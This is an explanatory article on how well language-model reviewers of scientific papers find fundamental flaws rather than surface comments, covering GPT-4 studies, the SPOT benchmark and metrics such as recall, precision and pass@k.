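# Language model reviewers of scientific papers: surface comments and fundamental flaws

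## What counts as a fundamental flaw, and how reviewers are tested for finding it

Scientific journals and conferences use peer review to check research before they publish it. Researchers from the same field judge whether a paper's claims are correct, new and significant, and advise an editor or conference committee to accept or reject it. The authors also receive the reviewers' comments and use them to repair the paper. The number of papers to review is growing fast. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions, up from 6,538 in 2023, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

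Many reviewers have turned to large language models (LLMs). Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector from Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, on the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It classed 21% of them (15,899 reviews) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it classed none as fully AI-generated. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any LLM use and held them responsible for the output. Outright bans only partly work. At ICML 2026, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who worked under a ban told Kim and colleagues that they had used an LLM anyway.

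An *LLM reviewer* is any model, alone or inside a larger program, that reads a paper and writes criticisms of it. In a *zero-shot review*, the model criticizes the whole paper in response to a single prompt. A *review system* calls one or more models many times on parts of the paper and merges their comments.

People who receive these reviews disagree about their worth. Emi describes them as long and shallow, full of requests for more ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), larger test sets and further clarification. Such generic, cosmetic or minor criticisms are *surface comments*. But *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the authors who tried a Google review system before submitting, who credits it with finding "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us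 for months". Fixing it took seven or eight pages of new technical content.

### Where a flaw sits and what it does to the conclusion

Arguments about LLM reviewers often run together two properties of a flaw. One is where a reader can see it. A *local error* shows at a single place, such as a wrong equation or a mismatched number. A global flaw appears only when the reader compares distant parts of the paper, or holds the whole paper against the question it set out to answer. The other property is weight. A *fundamental flaw*, which reviewers also call fatal or invalidating, is a fault that, if real, removes the support for the paper's main conclusion. A minor flaw leaves the conclusion standing. Any location can go with any weight, as four invented cases show:

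- Local and minor: a table gives a method's accuracy as 84.2% and the text gives 82.4%. The rival method scores 61%, so the conclusion holds on either number.
- Local and fundamental: a theorem states that every continuous cost function on the open interval (0, 1) has a lowest value. One line of the proof borrows a result that holds only for closed intervals. The function f(x) = x keeps falling towards 0 and never gets there, so the theorem is false.
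- Global and minor: the methods section measures training time in steps, and the appendix measures it in passes over the data. Each page is correct by itself. A reader who compares the two sets of curves will be puzzled for a while, and no result changes.
- Global and fundamental: a team wants to know whether a tutoring program improves pupils' understanding of algebra. It assigns 2,000 pupils at random, loses none of them, analyses the data properly and finds that pupils with the program complete more exercises. The experiment is sound, but it measures practice, and the paper draws a conclusion about understanding.

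The tutoring paper has a *framing flaw*, which is a fault in a paper's question, measurements or claimed contribution. A paper can have one even if the authors carry out every step correctly. A *methodological flaw* is a fault in the study's design or analysis, such as broken randomisation or test data that leaked into the training data. Methodological flaws can be local, such as a sentence that names the wrong statistical test, or global, such as a leak that readers can find only by comparing the data section with an appendix.

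How serious a flaw is depends on what the paper claims. The tutoring team's data would have supported the narrower conclusion that pupils practise more. An LLM reviewer that checks one passage at a time can therefore spot an error without having a basis for judging how much it matters. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that invalidate a paper's claims from limitations that do not, such as an oversight in the literature review or too few ablations.

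*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, told some authors in 2021 that a fatal flaw was, for example, "an error in a major result that cannot easily be fixed". A broken proof with a quick repair is not fatal by that wording, but it is fundamental by the definition above, because the paper as written does not support its theorem. Experts also disagree about particular cases. NeurIPS had two committees review some papers that year, and for two of those papers the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal.

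### Where the right answers come from

To score an LLM reviewer, researchers need *ground truth*, an independent record of what is wrong with the paper. One source is human reviews of the paper. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers, using the overlap between two humans as the baseline. It also tested whether the feedback was generic by replacing GPT-4's comments on a paper with those it wrote about a different paper from the same journal and category. If GPT-4 produced only generic comments, the overlap with the human reviews would change little.

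One weakness of scoring LLM reviewers by their overlap with human reviews is that humans miss a great deal. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recount an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews caught a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. An LLM reviewer gets no credit for finding a flaw that the humans missed, but does get credit for repeating a common, trivial complaint. Human reviews also overlap little with each other. Kim and colleagues found that a second human raised 25.8% of the points in a first human's review, and an LLM reviewer raised 27.1%. A low score may therefore just mean that the reviewers noticed different things.

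*Natural errors* are mistakes that a paper's own authors made, known from a later correction, retraction or withdrawal. Using them avoids depending on reviewers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark built from such cases that includes only errors that the original authors had acknowledged and that a reader could identify from the paper alone. These errors are real and somebody thought them serious enough to act on, but the record includes only errors that somebody caught. It favours faults that can be pointed to and proved, because a journal will rarely retract a competent study for asking the wrong question. Retraction notes can also be vague about the exact error, as Xi and colleagues point out, and a withdrawn preprint that was never peer reviewed may contain mistakes besides the stated one.

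Researchers can also test reviewers with *planted errors*, faults they insert themselves so that they know exactly what a reviewer should find. Xi and colleagues had LLMs rewrite passages of accepted conference papers to undermine a central claim. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted local edits to the mathematics, false claims, faulty reasoning, and errors of experimental design or analysis. The method takes little enough effort to cover hundreds of papers, and it can test for fundamental flaws as well as minor ones. But if someone changes the description of a trial's randomisation in one paragraph, the rest of the paper may still describe the sound trial, and a reviewer can notice the contradiction without understanding why randomisation matters. A framing flaw is even harder to plant because it affects the question, the measurements and the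 conclusion together.

Expert ratings start with the criticisms in a review and check them against the paper. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Such ratings can capture a framing flaw or a problem nobody had noticed before, but not what a review leaves out, so a review that misses the fatal flaw and makes four good smaller points will do well. "Significant" here means that fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, a much lower standard than overturning its conclusion. The work is also slow, taking 469 hours in total, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

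Authors' reports also leave out flaws that both the author and the tool missed, though an author knows the paper better than any outsider and can check a claimed bug directly. Jayaram and colleagues asked authors whether the Google tool had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix, and 35.4% of 733 ICML respondents said yes. The question doesn't distinguish fixes that saved a theorem from fixes that only tidied a proof.

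### Recall, precision and pass@k

Where a list of known errors exists, most tests reduce a review to a few counts. A true positive (TP) is a reported error that matches one on the list, a false positive (FP) is a reported error that matches none, and a false negative (FN) is a listed error that the reviewer missed. Then:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of known errors that the reviewer finds
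- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported errors that count as correct
- pass@k = (known errors found in at least one of k independent runs) / (all known errors)

Suppose a paper presents a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays, and the same patients appear in its training and test data. This leak is the paper's only known error, and it is fatal. An LLM reviewer makes 20 comments. Comment 14 describes the leak, 11 others are true but trivial, and 8 are wrong. Recall, the share of known errors found, is 1/1, or 100%. Precision, the share of comments that match a known error, is 1/20, or 5%. If experts instead judged whether each comment was correct, precision would be 12/20, or 60%. None of these figures account for the order of the comments, so an editor who stops reading after ten would miss the leak. A second reviewer that makes four true but trivial comments would score 0%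 on recall, 0% on precision against known errors, and 100% on precision as judged by experts.

Recall also gives every listed error equal weight. If the list contained the leak and three misprints, a reviewer that found only the misprints would score 75%.

Repeated runs raise recall but give people more issues to check. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that reports ten issues per run and has a 10% chance each time of including the critical error. If the runs are independent, ten of them have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding the error at least once, but they produce about 100 issues in total. This is a real burden for users. When Nguyen and colleagues opened a review system to the public, people complained most often about false positives and minor nitpicks.

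Large tests usually use an *LLM judge* to decide whether a comment matches a listed error. The term also covers a model used to decide which of two reviews is better. Son and colleagues counted a match only if the reviewer gave the right location and GPT-4.1 confirmed that both descriptions meant the same error. The judge did not assess whether the error was serious. Son and colleagues also treated their list as complete, so a genuine error missing from it would count as false and lower the measured precision. Jayaram and colleagues later used a more lenient judge on part of the same benchmark. It accepted any logically equivalent description, and a person audited each grade. They warn that their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

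### Why agreement with the verdict is a weak test

A simpler test is whether the LLM reviewer would have accepted the papers that a conference accepted, regardless of its comments. The problem with this test is that conference decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

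NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes the NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of this disagreement so far. It estimates from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025.

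Raw agreement rates overstate how consistent reviewing is, because most papers are rejected. In 2021 the two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but a rule that rejected every paper would have agreed with either committee about as often.

Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from causes other than flaws, and an accept-or-reject label does not distinguish these causes from flaws. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each review score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general leniency, and a personal opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members about papers on which two committees had reached different decisions in 2021, and 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases,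 experts differed over the value of the contribution, or one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work.

Comparing an LLM reviewer's decisions with a committee's doesn't show whether they had the same reasons. If a committee rejects a tutoring paper for measuring practice instead of understanding, an LLM reviewer that rejects it for its short reference list still counts as agreeing fully.

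## GPT-4 reviews compared with human reviews, 2023 and 2024

The view that LLM reviewers make only surface comments goes back to a few studies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so its scores are a poor guide to what an LLM reviewer can find today. Researchers still use the methods from these studies, but some of those methods cannot detect when a review misses a fundamental flaw, whichever model wrote the review.

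### How closely GPT-4 matched human reviewers

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, by a Stanford-led team, is the largest of these studies. The team collected 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023, with about 15,000 human reviews. GPT-4 received the first 6,500 tokens (word fragments) of each paper's text and captions, but not the figures. The average ICLR paper fits within that limit, but the average journal paper is nearly twice the limit, so GPT-4 often didn't receive the second half. The team used a single prompt to request a review outline covering significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions.

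The team then used GPT-4 to compare the reviews. GPT-4 reduced each review, human or machine, to a list of separate criticisms. It then paired points from two lists that raised the same concern and rated each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. The team kept pairs rated 7 or higher, because lower ratings did not always match human judgement. To check the method, people reviewed 12,035 possible pairs. The method had found 88% of the matches they identified, and they agreed with 78% of the matches it reported.

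The main score was the hit rate. If A is the set of GPT-4's comments on a paper and B is the set of one human reviewer's comments, then:

hit rate = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The share of GPT-4's comments that a human reviewer also made averaged 30.85% for the journals and 39.23% for ICLR. Between two human reviewers, the share was 28.58% and 35.25%, after the team capped the first human's list at the number of comments GPT-4 had made. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer slightly more than a second human did. Agreement was highest on rejected ICLR papers, at 47.09% for GPT-4 and 43.80% between humans, perhaps because weak papers have more obvious problems.

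The shuffling test showed that GPT-4 was not writing the same review for every paper. When the team substituted GPT-4's comments on a different paper, the hit rate fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for the journals and from 39.23% to 3.91% for ICLR. But a generic comment can pass this test by naming the paper's topic. In one example from the study, GPT-4 asked for more on the real-world implications of "membership leakage", the risk that outsiders can tell which data went into training a model. The same request would suit almost any paper if the topic were changed. The test would still count the comment as specific, because it would be unlikely to match a human comment on a paper about something else.

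The topics of the comments give a better idea of their depth. Two researchers sorted comments on 500 ICLR papers into 11 categories. GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as humans did, and asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often. Humans raised novelty 10.69 times as often as GPT-4 and asked for ablations 6.71 times as often. (Emi lists ablation requests among the marks of AI reviews in 2025, but in 2023 they were more common in human reviews.) An ablation can show that a paper's new idea did not cause the improvement, and a novelty objection can show that the claimed contribution is not new, whereas a request for more datasets usually doesn't challenge the main claim.

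The study's sample comments show the same difference. Under theoretical soundness, one human reviewer argued that a theorem was nearly empty because it amounted to saying that a well-trained model gives accurate answers. GPT-4's sample comment in that category was a request for a more detailed explanation of the analysis so that readers could follow it.

Researchers were still fairly pleased with the feedback. The team surveyed 308 who had uploaded their own papers, and 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful. Most (82.4%) rated it above the feedback of at least some human reviewers, and 65.3% thought it raised points humans had overlooked or underplayed, at least to some extent. The main complaint was vagueness. One participant said it lacked "in-depth critique of model architecture and design". The participants were volunteers, and the team warns that they were probably already interested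 in AI.

### Why overlap cannot show whether GPT-4 found the fatal flaw

The hit rate is the share of GPT-4's comments that match a human reviewer's, so flaws that GPT-4 misses do not lower it. Suppose a human reviewer makes five comments on a drug trial, one of which is that the placebo group also took the drug. GPT-4 makes six comments. Two match the human's requests for a larger sample and clearer figures, but GPT-4 misses the placebo problem, the only comment of the five that mattered. Its hit rate is still 33%, which is above the journal average.

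The team also calculated the share of human comments that GPT-4 matched. For the journals, GPT-4 matched 11.39% of comments made by one reviewer, 20.67% of those made by two, and 31.67% of those made by three or more. It was also more likely to match comments near the start of a review, where reviewers often put their main concerns. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* takes both patterns as signs that GPT-4 identifies major issues. That is possible, but reviewers may also agree on a point because it is easy to see. If a flaw takes unusual expertise to notice, only one reviewer may notice it, and GPT-4 matched comments made by only one reviewer least often.

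Another problem is that the team collected the journal papers after publication, so GPT-4 presumably read versions that the authors had already revised in response to the reviews. The authors had probably removed any fatal errors that reviewers had found in the first draft.

The scores also depend on how similar two comments must be to count as a match. In *MARG*, D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) reran the Stanford team's method on 30 papers with a different matching program, which also rated whether the generated comment was as specific as the human one. GPT-4 matched a large share of the human comments at the loosest settings, but that share dropped sharply when they tightened either the similarity or the specificity requirement by one step. Some doubtful pairs passed even at their normal setting. In one, a human objected that the datasets were too simple to be representative, and the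 generated comment asked for more datasets. Adding equally simple datasets would satisfy that request without addressing the human's objection.

### Asking for a review and asking for errors

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, directly tested whether GPT-4 could detect errors. They wrote 13 short computer science papers, most of them a few paragraphs long, and put one error in each. One prompt asked GPT-4 to check the claims and report any false ones, a second added a worked example, and a third presented the paper a few sentences at a time. Liu and Shah ran each prompt three times and counted an error as found if any of the nine responses identified it, so their score is a form of pass@9.

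GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors. It found 5 with the direct prompt alone, and only 13 of the 39 responses to that prompt succeeded. Eight other models of the time, including Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA, found none.

GPT-4 found an error in a paper about hiring. An earlier (also fictitious) study had concluded that a recruitment program was biased, because 220 of 1,000 applicants from group A got interviews and only 130 of 1,000 from group B did, although the two groups were equally qualified. The new paper breaks the figures down by company. Two companies interviewed 10% of applicants from each group, and two interviewed 25% from each. Group A had mostly applied to the less selective pair. The argument is sound up to this point, but the paper then concludes that the groups cannot have been equally qualified. GPT-4 pointed out that this does not follow, because the difference in where people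 applied already explains the gap.

One of the flaws GPT-4 missed was in a paper on sorting. A program that sorts R numbers by comparing them in pairs needs on the order of R log R comparisons in the worst case. The paper claimed to need only about √R log R if every number is greater than 9. This condition makes no difference, because adding a large enough constant to every number satisfies it without changing their order. For a million numbers, the claimed method would make roughly 20,000 comparisons, too few to look at most of the list. GPT-4 said the claim was theoretically possible in this restricted setting, and noted the lack of practical applications, a detailed proof and simulations. The criticism about the proof was fair, because the paper contained none, but the other two were surface comments, since the theorem was false.

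Liu and Shah observe that none of the six papers with missed errors included a full proof, so GPT-4 needed outside knowledge to see that the claim was false. The hiring paper did include the faulty step. The sample also has only ten distinct cases, because three pairs of papers are near-copies. GPT-4 solved six of the ten.

In one of these pairs, the same error is fundamental in one paper and harmless in the other. Both papers train a classifier to tell master's students' writing from PhD students' writing, and both state that if the classifier fails, the two groups write alike. This is a fallacy, since the classifier may just be bad. In the first paper, the classifier does no better than chance, and the paper concludes that there is no difference. GPT-4 caught the fallacy in all nine responses. In the second, the classifier is 80% accurate, and the paper concludes that the styles differ,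 which the fallacy does not affect. GPT-4 caught the fallacy there only when it received the text in small pieces. Liu and Shah suggest that GPT-4 did better on the first paper because the fallacy forms that paper's closing claim, which is a simpler explanation than the error mattering more there.

The prompt made a large difference in a pilot test by Liu and Shah. They wrote a paper claiming that any method of searching a sorted list of m numbers needs at least √m comparisons. The claim is false because binary search, which halves the list at each step, needs only about log m comparisons. For a million numbers, that is about 20 instead of 1,000. When asked to write a review, GPT-4 called the bound "quite impressive", requested more methodological detail and a fuller comparison with existing methods, and recommended conditional acceptance. Its review mentioned binary search and its log m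 running time but did not point out the contradiction. When asked to check the paper's claims, GPT-4 identified the bound as false, citing binary search.

This is only one paper, but it suggests that some of GPT-4's shallowness came from how it was prompted. A model asked for a review may imitate the usual form, praise followed by suggestions, without checking whether the claims are true. But asking a model to find false claims also suggests to it that there may be some. All 13 papers contained an error, so the experiment cannot show how often GPT-4 would have rejected a sound one. GPT-4 did raise some false alarms. In a variant of the sorting paper restricted to certain Fibonacci numbers, one response rejected the result because it wrongly claimed that 55 is prime, and a test that scored only the verdict would have counted this as a success.

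GPT-4 also had trouble judging which of two results was stronger. Liu and Shah gave it ten pairs of abstracts, each with one abstract clearly better than the other. It chose wrongly at least once in three attempts on six of the pairs. Counting a single wrong choice as a failure is stricter than the rule they used for errors. In one pair, a study of 342 people found no significant effect of coffee on walking speed (p = 0.05001), and an otherwise identical study of 212 people found a significant effect (p = 0.04999). GPT-4 preferred the smaller study all three times.

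### What experts made of the comments

In two 2024 studies, researchers labelled the flaws in LLM reviews. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang et al., 2024) presents ReviewCritique, a dataset of reviews of 100 natural language processing papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. Humans wrote 380 of the reviews, and GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus wrote another 60, covering 20 of the papers. Forty experienced researchers labelled the reviews sentence by sentence. Two worked independently on each paper, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The labellers marked a sentence as deficient if it misread the paper, gave no constructive feedback, was emotional or overly subjective, or criticised without evidence. Those who labelled the LLM reviews did not know that a model had written them.

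They marked 13.97% of LLM sentences as deficient, compared with 6.27% of human ones. Du and colleagues report each type of fault as a share of the deficient sentences. Converting these to rates per 1,000 sentences makes the two groups easier to compare:

| Fault | LLM reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for work outside the paper's scope | 43 | 3 |
| Superficial comment | 13 | 2 |
| Contradicts another part of the review | 12 | less than 1 |
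| Misunderstands the paper | 14 | 14 |
| Overlooks something the paper states | 8 | 12 |
| Shows a lack of expertise | 9 | 11 |

The models misunderstood papers about as often as humans did. Most of the models' extra deficient sentences were requests for more tasks, languages or analysis beyond the paper's scope. The models made slightly fewer inexpert remarks. Du and colleagues attribute this to the models writing such general reviews that they seldom made expert claims.

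The models also wrote similar sentences in their reviews of different papers. Du and colleagues devised a score that falls when similar sentences recur within a review or across reviews of different papers. Human reviews scored 6.04, Claude 3 Opus 4.09, Gemini 1.5 3.82 and GPT-4 3.34. This is compatible with the Stanford team's shuffling result, because sentences can follow the same pattern and still name different topics.

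The reviews' praise may be more worrying than their criticism. Over half of the sentences about strengths (53.2%) only rephrased the submission. For rejected papers, human reviewers had questioned 51.9% of the strengths that the models listed. A reviewer that accepts a paper's claims as given is unlikely to find that the main one is unsupported. The models' overall scores also didn't separate accepted papers from rejected ones, averaging 7.43 out of 10 for accepted papers and 7.47 for rejected ones, while human scores averaged 6.41 and 4.81. The comparison covers only ten papers of each kind, and all three models received a general request for a review, the kind of prompt that had failed in Liu and Shah's pilot.

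D'Arcy and colleagues built MARG, a review system designed to get better comments from GPT-4 by dividing a paper among several copies of the model. A leader copy sends questions to the others, and specialist copies cover experiments, clarity or impact. The experiments specialist first works out which experiments the paper's claims would require, so that the system can detect missing ones. A final stage rewrites or deletes weak comments.

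Nine researchers rated the output without knowing which method had produced it. They judged 71% of MARG's comments specific, compared with 40% for both a one-line prompt and the Stanford team's method. MARG produced 3.7 good comments per paper, the one-line prompt 1.7 and the Stanford method 0.3. MARG also produced 8.1 bad comments per paper, and six of the nine researchers found its reviews far too long. Still, GPT-4's comments became much less generic with more elaborate instructions, so the early results partly reflect how people were using the model.

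Specific comments can still be shallow. In one published example, MARG's comment listed six baselines already included in the paper's comparisons, then recommended adding more. While tuning their prompts, D'Arcy and colleagues deliberately damaged some papers, for instance by deleting a whole section or adding a claim that the method achieves artificial general intelligence. The system often had trouble recognising even these errors, though they do not report a rate.

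### What remained untested

These studies give good evidence that GPT-4, when simply asked to review a paper, mostly requested additions and seldom challenged the central claim. They give much weaker evidence about whether it could find a fundamental flaw. Only Liu and Shah measured how many known errors it found, and their test papers were so short that GPT-4 had little text to search. All 13 errors were false statements or bad inferences, so the study did not test whether GPT-4 could find flaws in a paper's framing. No one measured how often GPT-4 would report a fatal flaw in a sound paper.

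As a next step, the Stanford team proposed inserting errors into papers, from typos to mistakes in data analysis and equations. Later benchmarks did this with full-length papers and newer models.

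## SPOT: papers corrected or retracted after publication

SPOT, a benchmark that Son and colleagues released in May 2025, consists of full-length papers whose own authors later admitted a mistake, so its errors are real rather than planted. The best of the ten models they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an error in the benchmark. In 2026, Jayaram and colleagues reported that Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), a review system, had found 89.7% of the errors in one part of SPOT. Better models explain some of this rise, but the two teams also counted different errors and graded the answers differently.

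### How Son and colleagues chose the errors

The errors come from WithdrarXiv and PubPeer. WithdrarXiv (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of more than 14,000 papers that authors withdrew from the preprint server arXiv, with their comments on why. Its largest category, with 6,018 papers, is factual, methodological and other critical errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) points out that many of the comments are too vague to identify the error. PubPeer is a website where readers anonymously report problems in published papers.

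Son and colleagues narrowed these reports down in four steps:

1. GPT-4o kept only the reports that named a specific section, figure, equation or table. This left 1,855 from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer.
2. GPT-4o then removed reports that a reader could confirm only with outside material, such as the authors' code or another paper containing the same image. The team also dropped nearly all papers from before 2024, because models might have seen them in training. This left 58 and 215.
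3. The team kept a PubPeer report only if an author of the paper had replied and acknowledged the mistake. It treated an arXiv withdrawal as an acknowledgement in itself.
4. One group of people checked that each error was visible in the archived paper and wrote a short description of it. A second group audited the results.

The final benchmark has 83 papers and 91 errors. Seventy-six papers contain one listed error, six contain two, and one contains three. The average paper has 17.5 images and about 12,900 tokens of text, twice as many tokens as GPT-4 received in the Stanford-led study of 2023.

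Software converted the papers into text and images, GPT-4.1 corrected the conversion, and people checked that every error was still present. This cleaning was necessary because, in pilot runs, the conversion had garbled some equations and the models reported them as mistakes in the papers.

### What the filters leave out

SPOT contains 91 errors: 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated figures, 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures, 4 statistical errors, 3 wrong or mislabelled reagents, and 2 faults in experimental setup. Methodological flaws can appear only among the 6 statistical and setup errors. SPOT has no category for framing flaws.

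The selection steps explain most of this. The invented tutoring study would fail the first step because it has no wrong equation or figure to name in a report. The second step removes objections to novelty, because a reader needs the earlier paper to see that a result is not new. The third step probably removes many of the deeper disputes. An author can easily admit to a mislabelled image, but is more likely to argue when told that the whole study measures the wrong thing. Son and colleagues left out disputed errors on purpose, so that nobody would contest the answer key.

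High recall on a benchmark built from corrections and retractions doesn't show that a model can find the errors that people keep missing. A benchmark that draws on preprints will also include mistakes that a journal's reviewers might have caught. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports that withdrawn preprints have a very different profile from retracted journal articles, and quotes the retraction researcher Vedran Katavić, who says that peer review generally removes factual and methodological errors from manuscripts.

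Many of the errors in SPOT are also not fundamental. Son and colleagues use the outcome as a rough measure of severity. Of the errors, 59 led to an erratum, which corrects a paper without withdrawing it, and 32 led to a retraction. The retractions are mostly for errors in equations and proofs. SPOT therefore provides some evidence on whether LLM reviewers find fundamental flaws in mathematical work, but very little for clinical trials or laboratory studies.

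The models' instructions do not fully match this answer key. Son and colleagues instructed the models to report only flaws that "directly undermine the scientific validity" of a paper's methods, analyses or conclusions, and to ignore problems of presentation. But the key includes a paper by Ye and colleagues on a family of porous materials because it mislabels several samples, and Son and colleagues say that none of the paper's errors affects its conclusions. A model that detected the wrong labels and followed the instructions strictly would leave them out, which would lower its recall.

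### How the ten models scored

Each model received a whole paper, with its text and images in order, and returned a list of errors with their locations. The table shows averages over eight runs, with pass@4 calculated from four of the eight at a time. All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Precision | Recall | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 37.8% |
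| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 3.0% | 6.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.2% | 5.8% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.9% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.8% | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Recall of 21.1% means that o3 found about 19 of the 91 errors. If those 19 were 6.1% of its reports, it made about 315 reports, or 3.8 per paper. That is a short list for one author to check, but a person checking the whole set would have had to read about 16 reports for each listed error it found.

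The averages hide large differences between types of error. The next table gives pass@4 for the four strongest models, taken from the detailed results in the appendix of Son and colleagues. (Their main text gives slightly different figures for some of these, including 62.6% for o3 on equations and proofs.)

| Type of error | Number | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7, thinking | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
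| Equation or proof | 37 | 67.5% | 38.4% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Figure duplication | 27 | 0% | 5.5% | 34.9% | 41.1% |
| Data inconsistency | 18 | 25.7% | 36.5% | 29.3% | 19.2% |
| Statistical reporting | 4 | 88.4% | 57.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Reagent identity | 3 | 62.7% | 0% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| Experimental setup | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a single run, o3 found about 17 errors on average, about 12 of them in equations or proofs. It never found a duplicated figure. GPT-4.1 showed almost the opposite pattern, so the ranking of the two models depends on the mix of errors. The team partly chose that mix, cutting the number of duplicated figures because they dominated early versions of the dataset. If duplicated figures had made up more than about 60% of the errors, GPT-4.1 would have beaten o3. The bottom three rows contain only nine errors in total, too few to support a conclusion about methodological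 flaws.

Part of the difficulty was finding the error in a long paper. For 36 errors outside the equation and proof category, Son and colleagues repeated the test but gave the models only the page that contained the error. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 8.5 for o3, but by only about 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The team did not try this with proofs, because a page of mathematics often depends on notation and results from elsewhere in the paper.

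OpenAI's o4-mini also did better with more computation. Its score rose almost linearly as the setting for how long it reasons before answering went from low to high.

### How much the results changed from run to run

o3 found different errors on different runs. The share of equation and proof errors it found rose from 33.6% in one run to 67.5% across four, so it could recognise many errors that it usually missed.

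Son and colleagues express this instability as a confidence score. Suppose a model finds an error in c of its eight runs. If someone draws K of those runs at random, the chance that at least one of them contains the error is

1 − C(8 − c, K) / C(8, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. An error found in two of the eight runs scores 25% for K = 1 and 79% for K = 4. An error that the model misses three times out of four can therefore count as mostly found under pass@4.

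The confidence scores clustered near zero. Only two of 498 model-paper pairs reached full confidence, both with o3. The scores were only weakly related to pass@4 across error types. Son and colleagues conclude that the models are badly calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poor guide to how well they do.

The word "confidence" is misleading here, because the score measures how consistently a model finds an error, not how sure the model says it is. The score also covers only the errors on the list. An editor without a list would want to know whether a problem reported in six runs out of eight is more likely to be real than one reported once. To answer that, the team would also have had to track how often false reports recurred.

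### When a correct criticism counts as wrong

The precision figures depend on SPOT's rule that a report counts as false unless it matches a listed error. Suppose a perfect reviewer found all 91 listed errors, plus three other genuine problems in each paper. All 340 of its reports would be correct, but its precision would be 27%. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, likewise notes that SPOT's precision is "not critique truth rate". *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which builds a similar benchmark from 100 mathematics papers, instead treats its count of unmatched reports as an upper limit on false alarms.

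To justify the rule, Son and colleagues asked experts to examine the reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made on a few of the papers. Petersen and Tommasi had withdrawn one of these, a mathematics paper on configuration spaces (the ways of placing several points in a space), because a gap in the core arguments for two theorems invalidated most of it. Both models reported problems only in Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. o3 objected to the paper's use of a standard result, the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, but the paper had used it correctly. Gemini's calculation was reasonable until it relied on a false claim, a mistake that the experts compared to a student's.

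A second mathematics paper, by Park, Park and Yoo, had a theorem that held only under an assumption they had introduced by accident. On the cleaned-up text, o3 reported no errors. Gemini flagged a different hidden assumption behind the same theorem, so a reader who checked only the location would have counted its comment as correct. The experts considered the comment fair advice about the writing but did not think it identified an error.

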